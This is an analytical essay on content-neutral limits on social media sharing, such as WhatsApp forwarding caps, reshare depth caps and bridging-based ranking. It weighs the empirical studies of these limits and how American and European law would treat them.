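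Gillespie asks scholars to accept as axiomatic that universal principles of fairness "cloak and reaffirm systems of inequity". That asks too much, because a critic who starts from this axiom will find partiality in every general rule, including whichever one the critic would prefer. Critics need to know what effect reduction has and whether it differs between, say, white nationalists and sex workers, but Gillespie acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows this.

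A critic who has measured the inequality against a stated baseline must still connect it to something the company did or failed to do. This is easy in the Chinese case, because the government chose which sites to slow. With a content-blind limit, the best evidence may be a fairer alternative that the company rejected. For example, the company could replace the growth ceiling of 10% a day with one of 10% or 5,000 followers a day, whichever is greater. The small account with 50,000 people waiting to follow it would then need ten days instead of six weeks, and the limit on large accounts would stay the same. The change might also help spammers who open many new accounts, which would be a good reason to refuse it. If the company refuses without such a reason, critics can fairly suspect that it likes the advantage the rule gives to established accounts.

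A company is also taking sides if it tightens its circuit breaker when the opposition's posts are spiking and relaxes it when the government's are, even if each version of the rule is content-blind. To show this, a critic needs a record of when the company changed the limit and what was spreading at the time.

The videos of Castile and Floyd are a harder case because circuit breakers are meant to slow sudden surges of interest, so the critic can't point to a small adjustment that the company should have made. The better complaint is that the burden falls on people who have no other way to be heard. If a circuit breaker slows a police department's post, the department can hold a press conference, but a bystander with a phone probably can't. This complaint has force even if nobody at the company has any opinion about the police. The company might answer that the same limit stops rumours that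 could get someone killed. But it would then have to say how much delayed news it will accept in exchange for fewer rumours, and it can't decide that by counting views.

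## The case for choosing values openly

Some critics think companies should state openly what their limits are for and stop calling them neutral. Many of them want platforms to identify harmful posts and slow only those. Others want designers to say what kind of public conversation they are trying to encourage, and to let the people affected approve or reject that aim.

### Slowing only the harmful posts

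Facebook has argued against limits that ignore content. It has said that it limits reshares only "sparingly", because the measure is "so blunt" that it also reduces harmless speech. This explanation is convenient for a company that earns money from resharing, but any limit that ignores content has this drawback.

Suppose that 1,000 posts travel past the second reshare in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A depth cap stops all 1,000, or nine harmless posts for every harmful one. Now suppose a classifier stops 80 of the harmful posts and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones, or 45. That is a much better ratio. How much worse a real cap would do than a classifier depends on the share of posts travelling that far that are harmful.

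The comparison changes in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data. If the classifier flags only 30 of the 100 harmful posts and 20% of the harmless ones, it stops six harmless posts for every harmful one. Facebook's violence-prevention team wanted content-agnostic measures for countries where classifiers had gaps of this kind. A platform could use classifiers in English and caps in Amharic, but then Amharic speakers would lose more harmless speech because the company had invested less in their language.

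Someone must also define "harmful". A private company can write its own definition, but if an American government ordered platforms to slow posts it considered harmful, courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test for laws on speech.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran with Meta, which owns both platforms, during the 2020 American presidential election. It lasted from 24 September to 23 December, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade press report. They removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users who had agreed to take part. A source counted as untrustworthy once Meta had given it two strikes for misinformation, based on the ratings of outside fact-checkers.

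Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of the ten outcomes they had chosen in advance, which included belief in false claims, political polarisation and trust in the media. They found no effect even among people who had previously seen the most content from these sources, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

The change in what people saw was small in absolute terms. AdNews gives average daily views of untrustworthy content as 5.6 without the treatment and 2.6 with it on Facebook, and 22.9 and 10.6 on Instagram. The treatment cut views by only just over half, presumably because participants also came across these sources outside the feeds that the experiment changed. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, notes in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy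 social media is rare* (2026) that a Facebook user lost about three posts out of 250 a day. From early November, Meta also applied 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods for all users, including the control group, so the experiment tested a further reduction on a platform that already had fewer falsehoods than usual.

Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that this experiment and others from the same project show that algorithms strongly affect what people see and do but do not influence their political opinions. She adds that people who encounter such content already hold firm views. That may be right, but the experiment cannot rule out that three posts a day were too few to matter. It also provides little evidence about riots, because a rumour about kidnappers can get someone killed if twenty people believe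 it, and so few people would barely change the average in a survey of attitudes.

An experiment on some users also barely changes publishers' incentives. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can read. In 2020 the untrustworthy sources could still reach nearly all their usual audience, so they had little reason to change. It is uncertain whether a permanent measure would reform them. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, found that most of Twitter's measures against health misinformation had lasting effects on automated accounts, but perhaps not on human ones.

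The definition of "untrustworthy" was both too narrow and too broad. A source counted as trustworthy until the fact-checkers and Meta's matching software had caught it twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. Once a page had two strikes, the measure applied to its accurate posts as well as its false ones, so it was still blunt, though it affected fewer speakers.

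It also depended on fact-checkers whom the company could dismiss. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in 2025, so it can no longer apply the two-strike rule there. A forwarding limit would have been unaffected by that decision. But the missing effect on attitudes doesn't much strengthen the case for blind limits, because a related experiment that removed reshares from feeds barely changed attitudes either.

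### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostility instead of unreliable sources and did find a change in attitudes. They studied 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds, so X had no part in the study.

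An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days before the week of treatment. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

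Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years' change in American partisan feeling, which makes a small effect sound large. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers measured feelings the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, as expected if hostile posts were the cause.

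Hostile posts are far more common than posts from untrustworthy sources, which may explain why this worked when removing those sources did not. The extension demoted a median of 22 posts per user per day, while the typical Facebook participant in 2020 lost about three. The platforms, years and methods also differed, so this is only a guess.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had removed no posts because "there might be censorship concerns". Leaving posts available makes the intervention milder, but Gillespie would still call it moderation, and it rests on contestable judgements. The eight features include biased evaluation of politicised facts and support for undemocratic candidates, so the model has to decide which candidates are undemocratic. A refusal to work with the other party counts towards hostility whether that party wants to lower taxes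 or cancel an election.

These judgements would affect many posts, since about a third of the political posts participants saw before the treatment began met the definition of hostile. Piccardi and colleagues describe the approach as bipartisan because Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. That is good evidence about how readers respond, but people who write posts would also want to know whether the model demotes both parties' posts at similar rates.

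### Rewarding posts that both sides like

Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, starts from the premise that "there are no 'true defaults' and no neutrality". Critics who say that every limit favours someone would agree, but Ovadya also recommends a particular value. He wants platforms to reward posts that people on opposing sides respond to positively.

Like the Center for Humane Technology, he thinks politicians stir up division because platforms reward it with attention. Letting each user choose a feed would not solve this, because a politician could still succeed by provoking all the users who had chosen angry feeds.

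A simple way to rank posts by approval across a divide is to score each one by its likes from the side that likes it less. Suppose a platform has 100 opponents and 100 supporters of the plan to close the main street. A post calling the plan a plot against small businesses gets 80 likes from opponents and 2 from supporters. A proposal to close the street only on Sundays gets 35 from opponents and 30 from supporters. Ranking by total likes puts the post alleging a plot first, by 82 to 65, while ranking by the lower of the two counts puts the Sunday proposal first, by 30 to 2.

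The platform can do this without reading either post, although it has to infer which side each user is on. Ovadya recommends such content-neutral versions for languages that software understands poorly. Like the forwarding limit, his proposal can use a neutral rule, but its purpose is openly to favour agreement over division.

That purpose can also harm people. If a car has just hit a child, the parents' demand to close the street completely may deserve attention even though half the town dislikes it. Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging could hamper activism, and proposes research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) add in *Bridging systems* that both sides may share a prejudice. A post blaming the traffic on a small immigrant community might get 40 likes from each side, which would rank it first on approval across the divide even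 though it came second on total likes.

They also cite an intervention that reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence. Someone who wants to "reduce division" must therefore decide which of the two matters more, and can't settle that with data on likes.

X already uses a version of this approach in Community Notes, which lets volunteers add context to posts. As *Community Notes* (2025) explains, the public sees a note only if enough raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. X's model places raters along a single line, roughly from left to right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found a second, largely independent division, which may reflect trust in institutions. If a note appeals to one end of that second division, the model can wrongly score it as having little appeal, even if both left and right support it. Choosing which divisions to measure thus affects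 which notes appear.

The smallest language communities also lose notes because they have too few raters to show agreement between opposing sides. Ranking by reactions doesn't require software that can read Amharic, but it still requires enough Amharic speakers who disagree with one another and are willing to rate.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of promoting constructive content on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 users to one of the five or to a control group, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the five treatments narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Wojcieszak also co-authored this study, and its result is hard to reconcile with her view that algorithms don't change political attitudes.

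The treatment closest to Ovadya's proposal replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. It did not significantly reduce polarisation by itself. Only two treatments did. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from credible outlets. Each treatment had about 1,400 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. But the result gives little support to the idea that approval across a divide works better than judging content directly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

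### Who approves the aim

Ovadya does not want companies to choose these values alone, since they have profits and political allies to protect. He distrusts politicians as well, because control over attention could help them stay in office. He proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the people affected hears from experts and interested groups, deliberates and decides what ranking should reward. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging.

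However, he wants platforms to make bridging the default until an assembly has met. He argues that nobody voted for ranking by engagement either, so waiting would only favour the status quo. But bridging would also lack a democratic mandate, since a company that followed his advice would be choosing a value for its users and asking for their approval later.

An assembly could also choose a content-blind limit. Its members might decide that a depth cap is worth having even though it stops harmless posts, because they trust neither the company's classifiers nor its definition of harm. Supporters of blind limits would welcome the result and share the assembly's wish to keep moderators from ruling on individual posts. The assembly would only have to admit that it had accepted the loss of those harmless posts.

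## How American law tests whether a limit is content-neutral

If a citizens' assembly recommended a depth cap and an American legislature enacted it, opponents would sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the cap was content-neutral. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids governments from abridging "the freedom of speech", but courts apply it much more strictly to some laws than to others.

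A law that regulates speech because of its subject or message faces strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that it advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Most neutral laws survive. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) explains that the test is gentler because neutral laws are less likely to remove particular ideas from public debate.

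A content-neutral law can still be unconstitutional. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a Massachusetts law keeping people 35 feet away from abortion clinics was content-neutral, but struck it down because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive ways to keep the entrances clear.

### A bandshell, a church sign and a billboard

The leading case on loudspeakers is *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). New York City required performers at an open-air bandshell in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician. Rock Against Racism, which held concerts there, argued that this interfered with its music. The Supreme Court mainly asked whether the city had adopted the rule because it disagreed with a message. It found that the city had instead wanted to control noise and make sure audiences could hear.

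The city could have set a maximum volume instead, but the Court held that a neutral rule need not be the least restrictive option. The rule only had to fit its aim reasonably well and leave performers ample other ways to communicate. The Court added that a rule with a neutral purpose stays neutral even if it happens to affect some speakers more than others.

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) made the wording of a law matter more. Gilbert, a town in Arizona, allowed ideological signs of up to 20 square feet to stay up indefinitely. Signs directing people to an event could be only six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. This burdened a small church that had no building of its own and used signs to tell people where it was meeting. Nobody showed that the town disliked the church, so the rule might have survived a test that looked only at purpose.

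The Supreme Court struck it down by applying a two-step test. A judge first checks whether the law's wording sorts speech by topic or message. If it does, strict scrutiny applies, even if the motive was innocent. If the wording is neutral, the judge then looks at the law's purpose. The law still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or adopted it because of disagreement with what they say.

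Some judges took *Reed* to mean that any rule is content-based if an official has to read a sign to apply it. The Court rejected that reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin, Texas, allowed digital screens on signs advertising something on the same premises but not on billboards advertising something elsewhere. An inspector has to read a sign to apply this rule, but only to compare the sign's location with that of the business. The Court held that the distinction was content-neutral, but warned that evidence of an improper purpose could still change the answer. A rule can therefore be content-neutral in American law even if officials must read the message to apply it. A forwarding limit can be applied without reading the message, so it should pass the first step easily.

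### Why unequal effects count for little

Justice Hugo Black wrote the sound-truck dissent that Keller cites, in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949). He worried that the ban in Trenton, New Jersey, favoured people backed by newspapers, but he would have let the city limit the volume of loudspeakers and the hours when they could be used.

The Court has never used a law's unequal effects to test whether it is content-neutral. In *McCullen*, nearly everyone who wanted to speak near the clinics wanted to speak about abortion, but the Court held that a law does not become content-based just because it affects speech on some topics more than others.

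Courts have a good reason not to require that a limit affect all sides equally, because such a test would expose even march permits and noise limits to strict scrutiny. But without it, a bad motive is easy to hide. If the town council in the main-street dispute passed the five-chat limit to hurt the parents' side, the wording would still count as neutral, and the parents would have to prove a motive that the councillors had probably never written down.

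Judges can partly correct for this at the later stage, when they ask whether a neutral law burdens too much speech and what alternatives it leaves. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri suburb's ban on most signs at private homes, even though it assumed the ban was neutral. One reason was that a window sign is cheap, and people of modest means may have no practical substitute for it. A bystander who filmed an arrest could make the same argument if a legally required circuit breaker limited the video's spread.

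Ignoring unequal effects when choosing the level of scrutiny is defensible if judges take those effects seriously afterwards, but they might not. If a video reaches 200,000 people instead of a million, a judge might easily conclude that its maker had ample means to speak, because the audience was still large.

### Would a legal cap on reshares pass?

Suppose a state law required large platforms to remove the share button from any post at a reshare depth of two. Its wording would be neutral, so users who challenged the law would probably argue that the neutrality was a pretext. If the law's sponsors had spent months promising that it would stop lies about vaccines, the users could cite those promises as evidence.

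*McCullen* would help the users, because the Court wrote there that a law would not be neutral if it were concerned with harms that arise from how listeners react to speech. A false rumour causes that kind of harm because it does damage when people believe it, whereas people can block a pavement whatever they say, or if they say nothing. A legislature that limited forwarding to slow the spread of misinformation, the reason WhatsApp gave in 2020, would therefore risk strict scrutiny even though the rule ignored content.

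A legislature's formal findings are the most useful evidence of such a purpose. Vermont restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records in drug marketing, and its legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to make that marketing less effective. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court used those findings against the state, though the law's wording also singled out marketing.

A few legislators' speeches are weaker evidence of a law's purpose. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card, the Court has been reluctant to strike down a law because of what some legislators said about it, as others may have voted for it for different reasons.

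A law can also be treated as content-neutral when only some of the motives behind it are neutral. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Legislators feared that China would collect data on some 170 million American users. They also feared that it would secretly manipulate what those users saw, which is a concern about content. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It held that the concern about data was neutral and that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

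Sponsors who wanted their reshare cap to survive in court would therefore be wise to put a neutral reason in the legislative record, such as reducing unwanted messages or compulsive use, and say little about vaccines. American law thus gives lawmakers a reason not to state their values openly, which is awkward for anyone who thinks they should.

The neutral reason would also have to justify the cap. Suppose the cap stops nine harmless posts for every harmful one. If the aim is to reduce harmful posts, the cap seems to restrict far more speech than necessary. The government could reply that although a classifier would be more precise, requiring one would make the law content-based. The cap fits much better if the aim is to reduce the volume of reshared material, because every reshare adds to the problem. In 1984 the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on posting signs on public property for a similar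 reason: each sign was part of the clutter. But the government would need evidence that volume does real harm and that a depth cap would materially reduce it.

Platforms would argue that the cap interferes with their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also said that a platform that compiles a feed according to its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. It did not decide whether a platform is also expressing itself when its feed responds only to users' behaviour.

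A share button mostly passes on what users choose to share, so a platform has a weaker claim that the button is its own speech than that its ranking is. Even if a judge accepted that claim, it would show only that a cap on sharing affects the platform's speech, and a content-neutral cap would still face intermediate rather than strict scrutiny.

### Private accounts and hidden like counts

Recent cases mostly concern children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The law depends on content, and three dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from children, and the age check burdened adults only incidentally. That reasoning does little to support a law about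 ordinary posts, which children have a right to read.

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, regulates several features that the state considers addictive for minors, though parents can switch the restrictions off. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law. Nelson (2025) wrote the decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

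One provision makes minors' accounts private by default, so that only people connected to the account can see its posts. This is a reach cap, and the ruling is probably the best guide to how judges would treat other caps. Like the delays Frischmann and Benesch propose, the cap depends on the relationship between speaker and audience. Nelson found it neutral because a connected user can receive any message. It also passed intermediate scrutiny, since minors who can't seek approval from a worldwide audience have less reason to keep using the app. A cap on everyone's posts would be harder to defend, because it would restrict adults and no parent could lift it.

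Another provision hid from minors the number of likes and shares a post had received. The judges held that this was content-based. A platform could show the post, and presumably say that others had interacted with it, but could not say how many, so the rule banned a particular statement. The rule failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters or taught families how to use them.

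The rule treated a like count on a prayer the same as one on a rumour, but it still depended on the content of the platform's own speech, because it singled out what the platform said about users' posts. A law that capped reshares might therefore be neutral even if a law that hid reshare counts was not. A law that dictated the words of a share prompt or made chatbots remind people to take breaks could also be found content-based, because courts often treat a requirement to deliver a particular message that way.

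Nelson also held that the law as a whole was neutral, despite an exemption for websites where users only trade or review products. He called this "a close question" and relied on *City of Austin*, where the Court explained that a rule can single out attempts to gain business without being content-based. The Ninth Circuit ordered the lower court to block the like-count rule and left the private-account rule in place.

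### Two laws with a one-hour limit

SB 976 also bars platforms from giving personalised feeds to users they know are minors without a parent's consent. Parents must be able to limit a child's time on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day. The Ninth Circuit had not decided whether such feeds count as speech, because the answer depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and supplied details of their algorithms.

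Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, ruled against the companies in August without deciding the question of neutrality. He held that they had not shown that their feeds expressed anything. Meta's software, for instance, estimates the probability that a user will like an item, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into a score. The user may then see a string of cat videos even though nobody at the company has decided that cats are good. Davila called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that moderation is different because people at the company write the rule against nudity or hate speech, and the rule expresses their judgement.

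If higher courts agree, a company whose content-blind software only predicts clicks may have no speech to defend, though one that judges posts by its own standards can invoke the First Amendment. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, regards the ruling as a blow to platforms and to minors who want to find lawful content efficiently. One can object that a magazine editor who picks cover stories from reader surveys is still editing. Davila would answer that the editor chooses the story, while the companies leave that choice to a formula. This difference is real, but it will shrink if ranking software comes to rely on models that interpret what posts mean.

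His answer to the users is less convincing. He held that the law leaves minors free to receive information because they can still search for it. But people can't search for something they don't know exists, and most of the Facebook users Braghieri and colleagues surveyed had not found their news pages by searching. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the law stops teenagers from receiving what other users post.

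The companies appealed, and MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to block enforcement during the appeal. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state asked the Ninth Circuit in October to uphold the feed restrictions. No decision on the appeal has been reported, so California can still enforce those restrictions and the one-hour default.

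Virginia's SB 854 uses the same number more broadly, limiting users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform, whatever they do there, unless a parent changes the limit. The state defended the limit as content-neutral because children could spend their hour however they wished. But the law exempts services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or online shopping, as well as interactive gaming.

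In February 2026, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that these exemptions made the limit content-based, as in *Reed*, because whether the law applied depended on the topic. The law also favoured material chosen by the provider over material made by users. The state had said that watching the children's cartoon *Bluey* at length was less harmful than "doomscrolling on Instagram", and Giles treated this as a preference about content. A child could watch a long religious programme on a streaming service but would need a parent's permission to watch a church service of the same length on YouTube.

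She accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest, but thought the state could do more to promote existing parental controls. She also objected to making parents override a limit the state had set. If parents had forbidden something themselves, the state could help enforce their decision.

Virginia could not save the law by deleting the exempted topics, because Giles found that it would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too. It burdened adults, who would have to prove their age, and it left out gaming, which can also be addictive. Covering games would fix the second problem but restrict even more speech. The ruling also suggests that a legislature could not exempt news from a circuit breaker without exposing the whole law to strict scrutiny.

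Virginia appealed on 3 March, according to NetChoice. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, voted two to one against lifting the block during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*. At a hearing, one judge told the state's lawyer that the law had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. No final decision has been reported, and the state still cannot enforce the limit against NetChoice's members.

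Appeals courts elsewhere have been more favourable to states. Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law* describes a divided ruling that let Ohio require parental consent for the accounts of children under 16. In October 2026 Georgia won an appeal over its age checks and restrictions on minors (Manins, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*, 2026). The same month, judges found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional and observed that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). This comparison with Donald Trump's platform suggests that judges may cite a law's even effect in its favour, although an uneven effect does not make a law content-based. All of these laws govern who may have an account, so the rulings offer little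 guidance on limits to how far a post may travel.

### Companies and European law

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so WhatsApp could limit forwarding to five chats, or to two, for any reason. *Moody* suggests that the Constitution often protects a platform's choices about what to carry. A user who thinks a company's limit favours someone has to seek a remedy outside the First Amendment.

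Unlike American courts, European courts do not first decide whether a restriction is content-neutral. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that restricts expression must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. Judges weigh the restriction against its aim whether or not it mentions content, so neutral wording helps the government but does not change the test. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design poses to public debate and to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform that adopted a reshare cap for this purpose would have to consider whose speech the cap limited, even if nobody had accused the platform of taking sides.

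## Do forwarding limits and reshare caps reduce falsehood more than other content?

A government defending a reshare cap in court, or a platform justifying one to its users, would need evidence that the cap reduces falsehood more than other content. A cap that removes half of all false posts and half of everything else reduces the number of posts but not the proportion that are false. Most of the evidence concerns WhatsApp's forwarding limit and Facebook's share button.

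### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp at first let users forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread through the app in India, and mobs lynched people they suspected. Scroll.in reported 22 deaths. In July the Indian government warned that it might sue the company, Fortune (2018) reported. The same day, WhatsApp announced that it would test a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where it also removed the button for quickly forwarding pictures and videos. WhatsApp extended the limit of five worldwide in January 2019, according to Fortune (2019), and limited much-forwarded messages to one chat at a time in April 2020.

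At the time of the 2019 change, a group could hold up to 256 people, so one forward could reach 65,536 people under the original limit, 5,120 under the limit of 20, 1,280 under the limit of five and 256 under the limit of one.

WhatsApp said its test in India had significantly reduced forwarding. In April 2020 it said its limits so far had cut forwards by 25% worldwide. It later reported that the one-chat limit had reduced "highly forwarded messages" by 70%. Social Media Today quotes that figure as a sign that such limits work.

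These figures show that people forwarded less, but they don't measure how many of the messages were false, because encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading them. If users were sending 1,000 highly forwarded messages a minute, 200 of them false, and the limit cut the total to 300, WhatsApp would have announced the same 70% reduction whether the limit removed true and false messages in equal proportion (leaving 60 false ones), only true messages (leaving all 200 false ones), or every false message (leaving none).

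Some of the fall may not be real either. Poynter (2018) reported that fact-checkers in Brazil had seen people save images and videos to their phones and send them as new messages, which removed the "forwarded" label. If a picture sent this way counts as new, the one-chat limit doesn't apply to it, and it drops out of the company's statistics while still circulating. Committed campaigners are more likely than casual users to do this, so if campaigns also spread more falsehoods, evasion weakens the limit's effect on falsehood more than its effect on other content.

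### What a delay does to a rumour

De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) built a simulation to estimate how much the limit slows a message, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They first joined public WhatsApp groups about politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and collected posts from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. The data cover 5,839 groups and 362,739 users in India, and 631 groups in the other two countries combined. Software gave near-identical images the same fingerprint, so the researchers could track 784,000 distinct images across groups. They then drew a network for each country, linking two groups if they shared at least one member.

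The simulation treats a message like an infection. A user is "susceptible" before seeing the message, "exposed" after seeing it and "infected" after sharing it. A randomly chosen user sends the message to some groups, up to the forwarding limit. Everyone in those groups is then exposed and has a fixed probability of sharing it. The process repeats until the message dies out or everyone has shared it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues ran the simulation with limits of 256, 20 and five.

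Lower forwarding limits slowed the message without stopping it. The paper reports a slowdown of about tenfold in its results, but up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256 in its conclusion. A message that people were keen to share could still reach the whole network quickly, probably partly because a limit of five makes no difference to someone who belongs to only four groups. The groups were also closely linked, with an average of about three steps between any two.

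Further simulations used the limit of five and waiting times taken from the real images. In one, the message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes. In Brazil, about half of the users had shared it after two days, while in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80%.

De Freitas Melo and colleagues call the message misinformation, but nothing in their model depends on whether it is false. An evacuation notice with the same probability of being shared would spread in the same way. The simulation can therefore show how much a limit delays messages, but not whether it delays false messages more than others.

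A uniform delay could even favour false messages if they are more exciting than true ones. Suppose people lose interest in any message after two days, which is as long as 80% of the real images lasted. Without a limit, a rumour about kidnappers reaches everyone in a district in two hours, and a notice about a clinic's new opening hours takes a day. If a limit slows both tenfold, the rumour takes 20 hours and still reaches everyone. The clinic's notice would take ten days, so most people would never see it.

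Even so, the delay might save lives, because the police have 20 hours instead of two to deny the rumour. That benefit depends on people passing the denial on. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites research by Pasquetto and colleagues, who found that WhatsApp users often reshared corrections they received from people close to them. The same forwarding limit applies to a popular correction, which also starts later than the rumour.

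De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest using the delay to identify misinformation, then switching off forwarding for that item or temporarily restricting suspect users. This could work much better than the limit alone, but somebody would have to decide which items and users to restrict, so the rule would no longer be neutral.

### What people forward in Uttar Pradesh

The best recent field evidence comes from Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*. They used more than five million messages from 5,953 groups, dated October 2023 to June 2024 and donated by 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Most earlier researchers could study only public groups, but this collection emphasises private ones.

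A professional fact-checker classified the 2,019 items from the first three months that carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. Messages with this label are subject to the strictest forwarding limit, one chat. About a fifth were misinformation, while well over half were ordinary messages such as greetings, adverts, jokes, news and religious texts. The limit therefore applied to almost three ordinary messages for every item of misinformation.

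Those counts don't show how selective the limit is, because privacy rules kept the researchers from labelling the rest of the messages. The limit would not be selective if a fifth of all messages in these groups were false, but it would be highly selective if only 1% were.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how each kind of message spread. They had data from only about 2% of the groups a message might have passed through, so they inferred the rest from when it appeared. In the table, breadth is roughly the number of new groups each group passes a message to, and depth is the number of steps the message travels.

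| Kind of message | Items labelled | Estimated breadth | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 401 | 3.68 | 4.86 |
| Hate speech | 111 | 3.78 | 4.89 |
| Political propaganda | 116 | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Ordinary, forwarded many times | 1,149 | 3.47 | 4.77 |
| Unlabelled | none | 2.85 | 4.50 |

The harmful messages spread further, and the differences are statistically significant. Small differences compound because each step multiplies the one before. By the estimates for misinformation, the last step reaches about 3.68^4.86 ≈ 560 groups, compared with about 3.47^4.77 ≈ 380 for much-forwarded ordinary messages. Liu and colleagues estimate that all three kinds of harmful message reach nearly twice as many people as much-forwarded ordinary messages, and about five times as many as normal messages in general.

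However, the difference is too small to be of much use for a depth cap. Misinformation travels 0.09 steps further than much-forwarded ordinary messages, so any cap that stops one will stop much of the other. The estimates are also rough. When Liu and colleagues tested their method on artificial chains about six steps deep, it overestimated depth by 17% to 25%, which is much larger than the 2% gap between the two kinds of message. An error that affects both kinds equally would not change their order, and the order held when the researchers varied the assumed share of groups in their sample from 1% to 5%.

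WhatsApp's limits were already in force when people sent these messages, so the study can't show what the limits changed. Perhaps falsehoods once spread much further than jokes and the limits narrowed the gap.

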